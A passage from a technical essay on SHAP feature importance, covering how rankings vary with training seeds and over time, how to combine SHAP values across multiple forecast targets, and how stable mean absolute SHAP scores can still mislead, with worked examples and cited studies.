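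*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) avoids some of this competition by calculating Shapley values for five groups of features. It also measures each group's effect on forecast error rather than on the prediction. A group with a positive value reduces the error on average, and one with a negative value increases it. The calculation takes a lot of computation, because five groups have 32 combinations and the model needs retraining for each one at every forecast date. To limit the work, the study reuses the settings selected for the full model.

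### Seed variation and change over time

A SHAP ranking can change between two months because of new cases, retraining on new rows, or random choices made during retraining. In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, Wu (2026) separated the effect of new cases from the effects of retraining, using simulated card transactions and an XGBoost classifier rather than a forecaster. Wu calculated a ranking for each of 21 months and compared it with the first month's, both with a fixed model and with one retrained every month.

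| Cases explained | Lowest Kendall's tau, fixed model | Lowest Kendall's tau, monthly retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All transactions | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Highest-scoring 1% | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Fraud cases | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Across all transactions, at most 1.5% of feature pairs changed order when the model was fixed, compared with 14.5% when it was retrained monthly. New cases alone therefore changed the overall ranking very little, although they changed the ranking for fraud cases more. *CredWise* (2026) reports similar stability for credit-risk predictions. The Spearman correlation between its 2017 and 2018 rankings was 0.996, even though the distribution of some inputs had shifted since training.

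Wu's comparison does not show how much of the effect of retraining came from the seed. Each XGBoost tree was trained on a random 80% of the rows and features. Even with the same seed number, adding a month of data changes which rows the algorithm draws, so every retrained model contains new random variation. Wu used five seeds to measure accuracy but reports none for the SHAP comparison.

*Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (2026), which compares explanations across years of crop field trials, is a rare example of a study that uses several seeds. It used five seeds for the XGBoost models that supplied the SHAP weights, kept the regression coefficients fixed, and checked whether explanations of the main response still agreed better across years than explanations specific to a plant's genotype. They did for target years 2020 to 2024, but the order reversed for 2019. This check covers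 one stage of the analysis and does not measure how often features change rank in a forecasting model.

The studies with a time element differ considerably in what they varied:

| Study | What changed between rankings | Were seeds varied for SHAP? |
|---|---|---|
| *The Attribution Impossibility*, AR(1) test | Separately trained models | Probably, but the description does not specify |
| *The Attribution Impossibility*, drift test | Noise added in each round | Not stated |
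| Xie and Tummala | Time-ordered training folds | No repeats described |
| Agyekum and Obese | Real-time or revised data | No repeats reported |
| Wu | Month and retraining | No, only for accuracy |
| *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* | Target year and seed | Yes, five seeds for the SHAP weights |

Separating the effect of the seed from that of the data requires several seeds in each training window. In the earlier 100-tree forest example, the gap between two features had a standard deviation of 0.04 across seeds. If an analyst trains one such forest each month, the difference between two months' gaps has a standard deviation of 0.04 × √2, or 0.057, even when the underlying relationships don't change. A change of 0.05 would then be unremarkable, while a change of 0.20 would be strong evidence that the data had altered the ranking. With ten seeds per month, the standard deviation of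 the difference between monthly averages falls to 0.018, and a change of 0.05 is much harder to attribute to the seed.

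## Combining SHAP values across several outputs

A model that forecasts load in five regions has five feature rankings for every seed. An analyst who wants a single list has to combine them, and the result depends on how the model shares its structure between the outputs and how much weight each output gets. These choices can change the top feature in the combined list even when each region's ranking is the same for every seed.

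### How a joint forest chooses its splits

*Local Interpretability of Random Forests for Multi-Target Regression* (Bardos, Mylonas and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to predict several numbers from the same features. An analyst can train a separate model for each target or use an algorithm adapted to predict them all together. According to scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* guide, adapting a tree takes only two changes. Each leaf stores one value per target, and the training algorithm scores each candidate split by its average improvement across all targets. The targets therefore share every split and differ only in their leaf values.

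Tang and Ishwaran (2017), in *Random Forest Missing Data Algorithms*, write the quantity that the best split minimises as

D(s) = Σ_k [ Σ_{i∈L} (y_ik − ȳ_Lk)² + Σ_{i∈R} (y_ik − ȳ_Rk)² ]

where L and R are the two groups that split s creates, y_ik is the value of target k in row i, and ȳ_Lk and ȳ_Rk are the group means. The squared errors are in each target's own units, so a target with very large values dominates the sum.

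Suppose one forest predicts both load in megawatts, with a standard deviation of 1,000, and electricity price in euros per kilowatt-hour, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their variances are 1,000,000 and 0.01. A split that explained all the variation in price would reduce the squared error by 0.01 per row, while one that explained only a ten-millionth of the variation in load would reduce it by 0.1. Training therefore selects splits almost entirely for load. A feature that affects only the price, such as the cost of gas, gets few useful splits and a low SHAP score for price, however much it matters in the market.

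Separate forests avoid this problem, because changing the units of a single target doesn't change which split is best. For a joint forest, the analyst can divide each target by its standard deviation before training. The R package randomForestSRC, which Tang and Ishwaran used, standardises the targets again at every node. The two methods can produce different trees. If targets are rescaled only once, a target has little influence on the lower splits after the upper splits have explained most of its variance. Standardising at every node gives the remaining variation full weight, even if most of it is noise. The scikit-learn guide doesn't mention scaling targets.

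Even after scaling, the number of similar targets still affects which splits are chosen. If 20 of 24 scaled targets respond to much the same features, they account for most of the sum, and the other four are predicted using splits that suit those 20.

A reply in the mailing-list thread *Need for multioutput multivariate algorithm for Random Forest in Python* (2020) explains that the joint criterion does not explicitly use correlation between targets. Sharing a tree only acts as regularisation. *Distributional Random Forests* (2020) notes that such forests estimate only the mean of each target, which separate forests could also do.

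According to the scikit-learn guide, a joint model trains faster and often predicts better when the outputs are correlated. The load-forecasting example in Probabl's *Multiple horizons predictive modeling* shows no such gain in accuracy. For forecasts one hour ahead, separate boosted models for each of 24 horizons had average percentage errors of 1.2% to 1.6% over five test periods, compared with 2.3% to 3.3% for a joint random forest. But the two approaches also used different learning algorithms, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of joint modeling.

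### Why the Shapley axioms keep outputs apart

Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, asked whether a Shapley-type rule could mix outputs, for instance by letting a feature's effect on price influence its credit for load. They started from the four axioms that define the Shapley value:

- **Efficiency:** the features' shares add up, as local accuracy requires.
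- **Symmetry:** features that always make the same difference get the same share.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of their shares.

When a model has several outputs, each feature's share is a list of numbers, one per output, and the axioms apply to the whole list. For example, two features are interchangeable only if they make the same difference to every output.

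Biccari and colleagues prove that the only rule that satisfies all four axioms is the ordinary Shapley formula applied to each output separately. To see why, suppose the expected predictions for load and price change by (a, b) once every feature in a set T is known, and not before. The dummy axiom gives zero to features outside T. Symmetry gives equal shares to the features inside it, and efficiency makes those shares add up to (a, b). With t features in T, each one gets (a/t, b/t), so its credit for load does not depend on the change in price. Any other pattern of predictions is a sum of such cases, some with negative values, so additivity keeps the outputs separate there too.

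This result goes only slightly beyond Shapley's original theorem, but it shows that the axioms do not determine how to weight outputs in different units, such as megawatts and euros, in a combined ranking. Biccari and colleagues stress that the result is conditional. A rule that relaxes additivity, or requires efficiency only for some weighted total, may mix outputs. Mean absolute SHAP already departs from the axioms for a single output, because absolute values no longer add up to the prediction. An analyst can still combine rankings, but has to justify the weights on other grounds.

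### Joint and separate models compared

A separate question is whether training one model for all targets changes each target's own ranking. Biccari and colleagues tested this with neural networks on data from 15,931 people, using blood and clinical measurements to predict age, sex and a metabolic risk index called MetSCORE. One network predicted all three outputs, and three networks of the same design predicted one each. They then compared the feature importance scores for each output:

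| Output | Cosine similarity | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.987 | 0.946 |
| MetSCORE | 0.995 | 0.900 |
| Sex | 0.974 | 0.864 |

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional, and it changes little when features with similar scores swap places. If two features score 10 and 9 in one model and 9 and 10 in the other, the cosine similarity between the two lists is 0.994. The Spearman figures are more informative about order. According to the paper, the reordering mostly involved less influential features.

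The paper does not describe repeated training with different seeds, so two single-output networks for age might also have agreed at only about 0.95. In that case, joint training made no difference. Biccari and colleagues removed strongly correlated inputs beforehand, which eliminated many of the pairs most likely to swap ranks.

They explain the close agreement with a bound. For the same case and background distribution, two models' SHAP values differ by at most twice the largest difference between the models' predictions. They don't report that largest difference. If the two networks disagreed by two years about one person's age, the bound would allow a SHAP value to differ by four years, which rules out very little.

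Target scaling is another reason for caution about forests. The joint network's training loss was a plain sum of the three outputs' losses, and the paper describes standardising the inputs but not the targets. If age stayed in years, its squared error was over 5,000 times that of MetSCORE. The joint network still predicted MetSCORE almost as well as the separate one (R² of 0.812 against 0.817), which is possible because each output has its own final weights. The targets in a joint forest share every split, so a joint forest trained on unscaled targets could give quite different rankings from separate forests.

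### Four ways to combine the scores

Let I_jk be the mean absolute SHAP of feature j for target k. Most combined scores are weighted sums of the form

C_j = Σ_k w_k I_jk

The choice of weights w_k matters a great deal when the targets have different units. Continue with load (standard deviation 1,000) and price (0.1), and suppose two features have these scores:

| | Load | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 300 | 0.01 |
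| Feature 2 | 200 | 0.06 |

Four reasonable-looking rules give three different answers:

| Rule | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 300.01 | 200.06 | Feature 1 |
| Sum after dividing by each standard deviation | 0.4 | 0.8 | Feature 2 |
| Average rank | 1.5 | 1.5 | Tie |
| Scaled sum, weighted 90% load and 10% price | 0.28 | 0.24 | Feature 1 |

The raw sum ranks features almost entirely by their effect on load, and price contributes very little. The ranking also depends on the units. With load in gigawatts and price in euros per megawatt-hour, the totals become 10.3 for feature 1 and 60.2 for feature 2, so the order reverses although the forecasts are the same. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.shap_wrappers*, part of an explanation library, uses a raw sum for its aggregated ranking. The code comments refer to classes, and a raw sum is easier to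 defend for classification because class probabilities share a scale.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the units. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, report SHAP values this way for German load, where a value of 1.0 is about 1,550 megawatts. The result still depends on the period used to calculate the standard deviation. If price spikes in that period raised the standard deviation of price from 0.1 to above 0.5, and the SHAP scores stayed the same, feature 1 would move back into first place. The analyst should therefore use the same standard deviations for every seed.

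A joint forest trained on raw targets has splits chosen for load, and its price scores come from those splits, so scaling the scores afterwards can't correct them. If the analyst scales the targets before training, the SHAP values are in standard deviations and need no further adjustment.

Dividing each target's SHAP scores by the standard deviation of the observed target keeps the scores small when the model can barely predict that target. Converting them to percentages of the target's total would instead give that target as much influence as the others. For example, if price has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its two features score 0.001 and 0.003, dividing gives 0.01 and 0.03, while converting to percentages gives 25% and 75%.

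Averaging ranks also avoids the problem of units, but it ignores the size of the gaps, so a near-tie counts as much as a clear lead. Adding a third feature can also change how the first two compare. Suppose feature 3 scores 100 for load and 0.03 for price. It ranks last for load but second for price, which moves feature 1 down to third for price. Features 1 and 2 were tied, but their average ranks are now 2 and 1.5, even though their scores haven't changed.

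Weighting by use bases the weights on the decision that the forecasts serve. In the example, feature 1 ranks first once load has more than five times the weight of price. A grid operator might accept such a weighting, but a trader probably would not. Bardos and colleagues' method, which explains a multi-target forest's prediction with one rule instead of SHAP values, similarly lets users set a stricter error limit for the targets they care about most.

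A method can also weight targets by their magnitude on purpose. *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* (2025) combines Shapley importance across environmental, social and governance scores, giving more weight to dimensions with larger magnitudes. This weighting is arbitrary unless a larger magnitude means a more important dimension, since magnitude may only reflect how someone defined the scale.

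For most forecasts whose targets have different units, dividing each target's SHAP values by that target's standard deviation is the best starting point, because it makes the easily stated assumption that a typical movement in one target matters as much as a typical movement in another. If the analyst knows how serious errors in each target are, weights based on that are better.

### Signed values and absolute values

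All the rules above take absolute values before combining targets. An analyst could instead average the signed SHAP values across targets first, as DASH does across models. Under the additivity axiom, these averages are exactly the SHAP values of the average forecast.

Suppose that a feature such as wind speed raises the load forecast by 50 megawatts in the north and lowers it by 50 in the south, while temperature raises both by 20:

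| Feature | North | South | Average of signed values | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | +50 | −50 | 0 | 50 |
| Temperature | +20 | +20 | +20 | 20 |

Wind speed has no effect on the average forecast in this case, so zero is the right answer for someone who buys power for both regions together, but not for someone who manages the line between them. Absolute values cannot cancel, so their average is zero only if the feature's SHAP value is zero for every target.

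The average of absolute values is never smaller than the magnitude of the signed average, and the two are equal only when all the nonzero values have the same sign. A large difference means that a feature raises the predictions for some targets and lowers them for others, which an analyst could not see from either ranking alone. Signed averaging also makes sense only when the sum or average of the targets is meaningful. Regional loads can be added together, but load and price cannot unless the analyst first converts both into a common unit such as money.

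### Separating seeds from targets

Disagreement between targets can look like instability. Suppose that a model has three features and three targets, and that every seed gives the same rankings:

| Target | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
| B | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 1 |
| C | Feature 3 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |

For any one target, the Spearman correlation between seeds is 1. Between targets A and B, the features' positions differ by 2, 1 and 1, so the squared differences sum to 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. The correlation is the same for the other two pairs of targets. If an analyst trained the model with ten seeds, pooled the 30 rankings and averaged the correlation over all 435 pairs, the result would be about −0.03, which looks like pure noise even though the seed has no effect on any of the rankings.

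If three targets rank three features in the orders 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, no single ranking can summarise them. Every feature has an average rank of 2. Majority voting doesn't give an order either, because two of the three targets put feature 1 above feature 2, two put feature 2 above feature 3, and two put feature 3 above feature 1. If the scaled scores are equally symmetrical, the combined scores also tie, and a tiny amount of seed noise decides the combined order, even when each target's own ranking is perfectly stable.

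A table of seeds by targets separates the two kinds of variation. The analyst trains the model with several seeds, keeps the training rows, settings, background data and explained cases fixed, and records the scores for every combination of seed and target. The following invented example shows the gap between two features in mean absolute SHAP, in standard deviations of each target. A positive number means that feature 1 is ahead:

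| Seed | Target A | Target B | Target C | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | −0.19 | +0.03 | −0.017 |
| 2 | +0.09 | −0.21 | −0.02 | −0.047 |
| 3 | +0.10 | −0.20 | +0.02 | −0.027 |
| 4 | +0.10 | −0.20 | −0.03 | −0.043 |
| Mean | +0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.033 |

Each column shows the effect of the seed. The order of the features is the same under every seed for A and B but changes for C. The column means show the effect of the target, with feature 1 ahead for A and feature 2 ahead for B. In the last column, feature 2 ranks first under every seed. Someone who checked only this combined ranking would find it stable and miss both the opposite order for A and the near-tie for C.

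With many features, the same table gives two average correlations, one between seeds for the same target and one between targets with different seeds. If both are high, one list can describe all the targets fairly well. If only the correlation between seeds is high, the targets need separate lists. If both are low, the analyst needs more trees or more seeds before comparing targets, because seed noise alone would make them look different.

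Comparisons between targets must use different seeds because a joint forest uses the same bootstrap rows for all its targets. A draw that raises one feature's rank can do so for several targets at once, which makes the rankings within a row of the table look more alike than they would with independent draws. For the same reason, averaging over targets cancels less seed noise than averaging over seeds. With 24 horizons and 20 seeds, joint forests need 20 training runs, while separate forests need 480.

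### Forecast horizons as targets

Forecast horizons usually share the same units, so scaling is less of a concern, but the features that matter can change from one horizon to the next. Suppose that the latest load reading has a mean absolute SHAP of 60 × 0.9^h megawatts for a forecast h hours ahead, and that temperature has a constant 25:

| Hours ahead | Latest load | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
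| 1 | 54.0 | 25 |
| 8 | 25.8 | 25 |
| 9 | 23.2 | 25 |
| 24 | 4.8 | 25 |
| Average of hours 1 to 12 | 32.3 | 25 |
| Average of hours 1 to 24 | 20.7 | 25 |

The latest load is the top-ranked feature in forecasts for the next eight hours and ranks second in forecasts for later hours. If the analyst averages SHAP values across hours to get a single ranking, the latest load comes first when the average covers 12 hours and second when it covers 24. Retraining with a new seed would not reveal that the ranking depends on the number of hours averaged, since the same pattern would appear with every seed.

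*TempShap*, from October 2026, directly measures when in the input history a feature acts and how its influence varies over the forecast, both of which a single score per feature hides. The method treats each combination of feature and lag as a separate player in the Shapley calculation. It also measures the effect on squared forecast error instead of on the prediction. For feature i, the horizon-impact profile D_i(h) is the average absolute contribution at forecast step h.

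The paper also measures how soon a ranking settles. It adds up each feature's contributions from the first step to step h, ranks the features by these running totals, and compares the result with the ranking over all 24 steps. The settling time is the first step from which Kendall's tau stays at 0.9 or above. The experiments cover a recurrent network (LSTM), a Transformer and a linear model called DLinear:

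| Data | Features | LSTM | Transformer | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather in Jena | 14 | 16 | 17 | 2 |
| Oil temperature (ETTh1) | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Exchange rates | 8 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

For the Jena data, the feature ranking kept changing until two-thirds of the way through the forecast in two of the models, but settled almost immediately in the linear model. How the ranking varies across the forecast horizon therefore depends on the model as well as the data. These results come from single training runs, so another seed might give different settling times. None of the models is a tree ensemble.

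The ranking by running total can settle early even if the rankings at individual horizons differ, because running totals respond slowly. In the load example, temperature overtakes the latest load at hour 9, but its running total does not move ahead until hour 19. An analyst who wants to know what drives the forecast for tomorrow evening should look at the ranking for that horizon.

The sign of a contribution has a different meaning in *TempShap*, where a positive value means that an input reduces the error and a negative value means that it increases it. Absolute values hide this difference. The paper tested the rankings by deleting inputs in order of importance and measuring how quickly the forecasts got worse. The signed ranking beat a simpler perturbation method in 24 of 27 runs, while the absolute ranking beat it in only 14. The advantage did not persist when deleted inputs were replaced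 with estimates based on the remaining ones, so it depends partly on the test.

Ordinary SHAP values can change sign over a forecast too. Hertel and colleagues explain a forecast of 168 hourly loads in which cold weather on the first days raised the predictions and milder weather on the last two days lowered them. Averaging the signed values over the week would cancel part of the temperature effect. The global importance chart for their Transformer combines many such explanations into one score per feature. Past load ranks highest, but the chart does not show which days each feature matters for.

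### What libraries and studies report

Most software keeps the SHAP values for each output separate. The R package treeshap returns a list with one result per output, and for survival models each result corresponds to a time point. SHAP's example notebook for multi-output regression draws its summary plot for one chosen output at a time.

Studies also often rank features separately for each output. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) trained one random forest for each of six outputs of a human physiology simulator, using 663 simulation runs. It compared each forest's top three features with those from Morris screening, which changes one input at a time and measures how much the output changes. The two methods agreed on all three features for five outputs and on two of three for the sixth, arterial oxygen. When the study recalculated the rankings for each combination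 of scenario and sex, all three features matched in only 23 of 48 comparisons. Ranking features separately for each output showed where the methods disagreed, which a single combined list would have hidden.

Some forecasting models predict many series through a single output, with the series identifier as a feature. The analyst then faces the same choice when averaging SHAP values over cases. In *Optimising Hierarchical Demand Forecasting with Explainable AI*, Kuti-Kreszács trained one boosted model on the sales of three products in five stores, and calculated mean absolute SHAP for all sales together and then by state, store and product. The previous week's sales ranked first overall.

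By default, the Python forecasting library Darts draws one summary plot for each combination of horizon and target, so a model with 24 horizons and five regions produces 120 plots. Darts uses TreeSHAP for the main boosting libraries but defaults to SHAP's permutation explainer for scikit-learn's random forest. Random forest rankings can therefore contain sampling noise unless the analyst selects the tree method.

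## How mean absolute SHAP can mislead even when it is stable

A feature ranking can be the same under every seed and still mislead. For example, when a list combines several targets, their units can fix the order whatever the seed. Mean absolute SHAP measures how far a feature moves one model's predictions, on average, over one set of cases. Readers often take it to show which features carry real information, which ones the model could do without, which ones matter in a typical case, or which ones cause the outcome. All of these inferences can be wrong in the same way every time the model is retrained.

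### Positive scores for noise

If a noise feature raises half of the forecasts by 2 megawatts and lowers the other half by 2, its signed SHAP values average zero, but its mean absolute SHAP is 2 megawatts. Part of this score reflects chance patterns in the training rows, and every seed uses the same rows.

*From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (Loecher, 2020) gives an early example. A forest of 100 trees used age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID to predict which Titanic passengers survived. The ID is an arbitrary number, but it received a sizeable SHAP score. The score hardly changed when Loecher shuffled the IDs at random, which is strong evidence that it reflected nothing about the passengers. Permutation importance, measured on rows that each tree had not seen, was almost zero for the ID.

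The ID scored well because it has many distinct values. A feature with 700 distinct values offers 699 places to split, compared with one for a binary feature, and the best of 699 useless splits usually looks better than a single useless one. Deep trees add to the problem because they split small groups of rows, where chance patterns are easy to find.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, proved a result of this kind for gain, also known as impurity importance. If the noise features are independent of the informative ones, their expected total importance is at most

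C d log(np) / m

for n rows, p features, maximum depth d, minimum leaf size m and some constant C. The bound does not cover SHAP, but their experiments found a similar pattern there. They simulated 1,000 rows with 50 features, in which feature j had j + 1 distinct values. Five of the first ten features were informative, so most of the noise features had more values than the informative ones. A second experiment used genomic measurements from 3,912 regions of the fruit fly genome, with simulated targets.

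They scored each importance measure by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen informative feature ranks above a randomly chosen noise feature. Guessing gives 0.5. The results for SHAP were:

| Features and task | Minimum leaf size 1 | Minimum leaf size 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, classification | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Simulated, regression | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Genomic, classification | 0.82 | 0.91 |
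| Genomic, regression | 0.96 | 0.97 |

In the simulated regression, SHAP did worse than guessing, so it systematically favoured the noise features. The task was extremely hard, since the noise in the target had 100 times the variance of the signal, and none of the eight measures tested scored above 0.58. The genomic regression had the same ratio of noise to signal, but SHAP separated the features almost perfectly. The genomic dataset had more rows, and its measurements probably had similar numbers of distinct values, so no feature had a large advantage from the start.

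Forecasting data often include both kinds of feature, such as a holiday indicator with two values and an air-pressure reading with hundreds. scikit-learn's regression forest also uses a minimum leaf size of 1 by default, which is the worse setting in every row of the table.

### Corrections for noise

The simplest correction is out-of-bag SHAP, which computes a row's SHAP values from only the trees that did not train on it. A feature then gets no credit for helping a tree memorise that row's target. Loecher found that this was not enough for the Titanic data, because the forest's predictions for unseen passengers still varied with their IDs. Multiplying each out-of-bag SHAP value by the outcome before averaging removed the ID's score, because that variation was unrelated to survival.

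Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, proposed shrinking the SHAP values instead:

1. Split the data into two parts and train a forest on each.
2. Compute SHAP values from both forests for the same part of the data. One forest has trained on these rows and the other has not.
3. For each feature, regress the values from the second forest on the values from the first. Call the slope β.
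4. Multiply the feature's SHAP values from the first forest by β.

Unlike a chance pattern, a real effect appears in both forests, so its slope is well above zero. In a simulation with one informative feature, the regression explained 91% of the variance for that feature and at most 5% for each of the four noise features. Multiplying each score by its slope gives a shrunken score, which can change the ranking. A noise feature with a score of 3 and a slope of 0.05 shrinks to 0.15, so it falls below an informative feature with a score of 2 and a slope of 0.9, which shrinks only to 1.8. A single bootstrapped forest can supply both sets of SHAP values, from its in-bag and out-of-bag trees.

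In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) keep the trees fixed and ask how far a SHAP value could move if a few extra rows of unknown class landed in the leaves. If n of a leaf's N rows belong to the target class, m extra rows put the leaf's probability between n/(N + m) and (n + m)/(N + m). With two extra rows, a leaf with 20 of its 60 rows in the target class could move from 0.33 to anywhere between 0.32 and 0.35, while a leaf whose only row is in that class could drop from 1 to 0.33.

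SHAP values are linear in the leaf values, so these ranges give an interval for each SHAP value. Zhu and colleagues average either the smallest absolute value in each interval, which penalises features that depend on small leaves, or the largest, which avoids dismissing a feature too early. They compared both scores with the earlier corrections, using the same design of 50 features as Loecher:

| Score | AUC in Loecher (2023) | AUC in Zhu and colleagues |
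|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Out-of-bag SHAP | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Shrunken SHAP | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Smallest value in the interval | not tested | 0.83 |
| Largest value in the interval | not tested | 0.81 |

Shrinkage was by far the best method in Loecher's study and the worst in Zhu and colleagues'. Loecher grew trees down to single-row leaves, whereas Zhu and colleagues' general protocol chooses a minimum leaf size between 5 and 20 and computes SHAP on test rows. Their forests had probably fitted less noise, which would explain why ordinary SHAP scored higher and would leave less for shrinkage to correct.

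Small differences in the right-hand column mean little, because it averages only five repetitions. If one informative feature fell behind 11 more noise features in a single repetition, the average would drop by 0.01. The evidence for the interval score as a correction is therefore weak. Out-of-bag SHAP is the only correction that beat ordinary SHAP in both studies.

The intervals may be more useful for warning that a feature's SHAP values could change when the model is retrained. Across four classification datasets, Zhu and colleagues compared the width of each feature's interval with the spread of its SHAP values over 100 forests trained on bootstrap samples, and found an average Spearman correlation between 0.80 and 0.92. A regression forecast would need a different rule for the extra rows, because an unknown target is not bounded by 0 and 1.

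Running more seeds would not expose a noise feature like the passenger ID, because its score would be similar in each new forest. Adding trees removes only the part of the score that comes from random draws. Computing SHAP on held-out rows usually lowers the score but does not bring it to zero. It is more revealing to compare the same rows' SHAP values between forests that trained on them and forests that did not, or to shuffle the suspect column, retrain and see whether its score falls.

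The ID's high score is wrong if it is read as a measure of what affected survival. Loecher points out, however, that the forest does use the ID, so the score correctly describes the forest.

### A score of zero for a feature that matters

Analysts also use low rankings to decide which features to drop. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) proved in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that even a score of exactly zero does not justify dropping a feature. Their result concerns interventional SHAP, which fills in unknown features from background data without regard to the known ones. TreeSHAP works this way when the analyst supplies a background table. The calculation then includes combinations of feature values that never occur in the data, and the model's predictions for these can cancel a feature's real contribution.

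A model with two features is enough to show how. It makes these predictions:

| | Feature 1 = 0 | Feature 1 = 1 | Feature 1 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 = 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 (never occurs) |
| Feature 2 = 1 | 4 (never occurs) | 1 | 0 |

The four combinations that do occur are equally common, so the baseline is 0.5. When both features are 0, revealing feature 1 first raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 2, the average of 0 and the impossible 4. If feature 2 is revealed first, the expected prediction is 1.5, and revealing feature 1 then lowers it to 0. The two changes, +1.5 and −1.5, average to zero, so the SHAP value of feature 1 is zero. In the cases where feature 1 equals 1, the changes are +0.5 and −0.5, and the last case mirrors the first.

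Feature 1 therefore has a mean absolute SHAP of 0 and feature 2 has 0.5. But in the cases that occur, feature 1 alone determines the prediction, which is 1 when feature 1 equals 1 and 0 otherwise. An analyst who followed the ranking would drop feature 1 and keep feature 2, which isn't needed to determine the prediction.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also give a remedy and prove that it works. Their method shuffles each column of the data separately, so that each feature keeps its values but loses its connection to the others. It then uses the shuffled table as both the background data and the cases to explain. In the example, feature 1 now scores 0.75 and feature 2 scores 0.5. If a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination that shuffling can produce, the model's prediction does not depend on that feature for any of those combinations.

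For small but nonzero scores, the guarantee is much weaker. Suppose a model has d features and predictions between 0 and 1, and a feature's mean absolute SHAP over the shuffled distribution is at most ε. Then the mean squared difference between the model and some function that ignores the feature is below d²ε. Always predicting 0.5 gives a mean squared difference of at most 0.25, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.25/d². With 10 features, ε must be below 0.0025. A similar bound holds for Kernel SHAP, with an extra term for sampling error.

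The bound also averages over shuffled rows. If the features are strongly correlated, only a small share of those rows are realistic, and the error on them could be larger than the average. Shuffled forecasting data will include rows that pair a midnight clock time with midday sunshine, so a ranking from it is a poor guide to ordinary forecasts. The shuffled table is better suited to checking a feature that the analyst plans to drop, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for eliminating features.

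The counterexample shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. It came from a linear program that searched for functions with this property. A random forest trained on targets of 0 and 1 could not predict 4 anywhere, because its predictions are averages of training targets. Partial cancellation seems more likely in practice than an exact zero.

Held-out rows would not expose the problem if they contained the same combinations as the training rows. Adding more trees would not expose it either, unless they changed the predictions for combinations that never occur. Models trained with other seeds might extrapolate differently and give the feature a positive score, but if they all extrapolated the same way, the feature would score zero with every seed.

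### Large effects in a few cases

Suppose public holidays make up 2% of days and lower a load forecast by 500 megawatts, independently of the other features. SHAP measures effects relative to the average forecast, so the holiday indicator has a SHAP value of −490 on holidays and +10 on all other days. Its mean absolute SHAP is 0.02 × 490 + 0.98 × 10 = 19.6. Suppose humidity also raises the forecast by 19.6 megawatts on half of all days and lowers it by 19.6 on the rest. The two features tie, although the holiday indicator has a large effect on a few days and humidity has a small effect every day.

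Other summaries separate them:

| Summary of the SHAP values | Holiday | Humidity |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| Range, from lowest to highest | 500 | 39.2 |
| Typical range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile | 0 | 39.2 |
| Share of days on which the feature has the larger SHAP value, ignoring sign | 2% | 98% |

The typical range protects against outliers, but here it misses the holiday effect altogether because fewer than 5% of days are holidays.

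The tie also makes the order depend on which days the analyst explains. With the background data fixed, a random sample of 100 days containing k holidays gives the holiday indicator a score of 10 + 4.8k. The indicator ranks below humidity in 40% of such samples, ties with it in 27% and ranks above it in 32%. An analyst who used the same 100 days for every seed would see the same order each time. Plotting the individual SHAP values would show the problem immediately, whereas held-out data would reveal it only if they happened to contain a different share of holidays.

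*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) compared similar summaries for a model that uses US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by mean absolute SHAP but were among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean (0.43, against 0.73 for capital gains) but were in the top three for 34%. Capital losses ranked eighth by the mean but second by range because of a few extreme values.

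They then interviewed seven developers who already used such tools. Each saw the standard ranking, then four rankings based on different summaries. As the researchers intended, the extra rankings made the developers less certain that they understood the model. Five looked at where the rankings disagreed to find new insights or start debugging. The top-three ranking led one developer to find patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is probably a data error. Participants also worried about how long comparing rankings would take. Seven interviews cannot show how often the extra rankings lead to better decisions, but the census results alone show that the mean can hide large differences between cases.

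Some later studies report more than mean absolute SHAP. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) adds the correlation between a feature's values and its SHAP values, which gives the direction of the effect, and the harmonic mean of the feature's rank across cases. The harmonic mean favours features that sometimes come first. A feature that ranks first in half of the cases and tenth in the rest has an ordinary mean rank of 5.5 but a harmonic mean of 1.8. But according to *φ-Table* (2025), the usual format is still a ranking by size, without direction or uncertainty.

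A possible solution is to calculate a separate ranking for each group of cases, but each ranking also depends on the background data. *VARSHAP* (2025) warns that SHAP can mislead in subgroup analysis because it fills in missing features from the whole dataset. If the analyst explains only holidays, the holiday indicator scores 490 against a background of all days and 0 against a background of holidays. The all-days background helps explain why holidays differ from other days, while the holiday background helps explain why one holiday differs from another.

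### Movement, accuracy and cause

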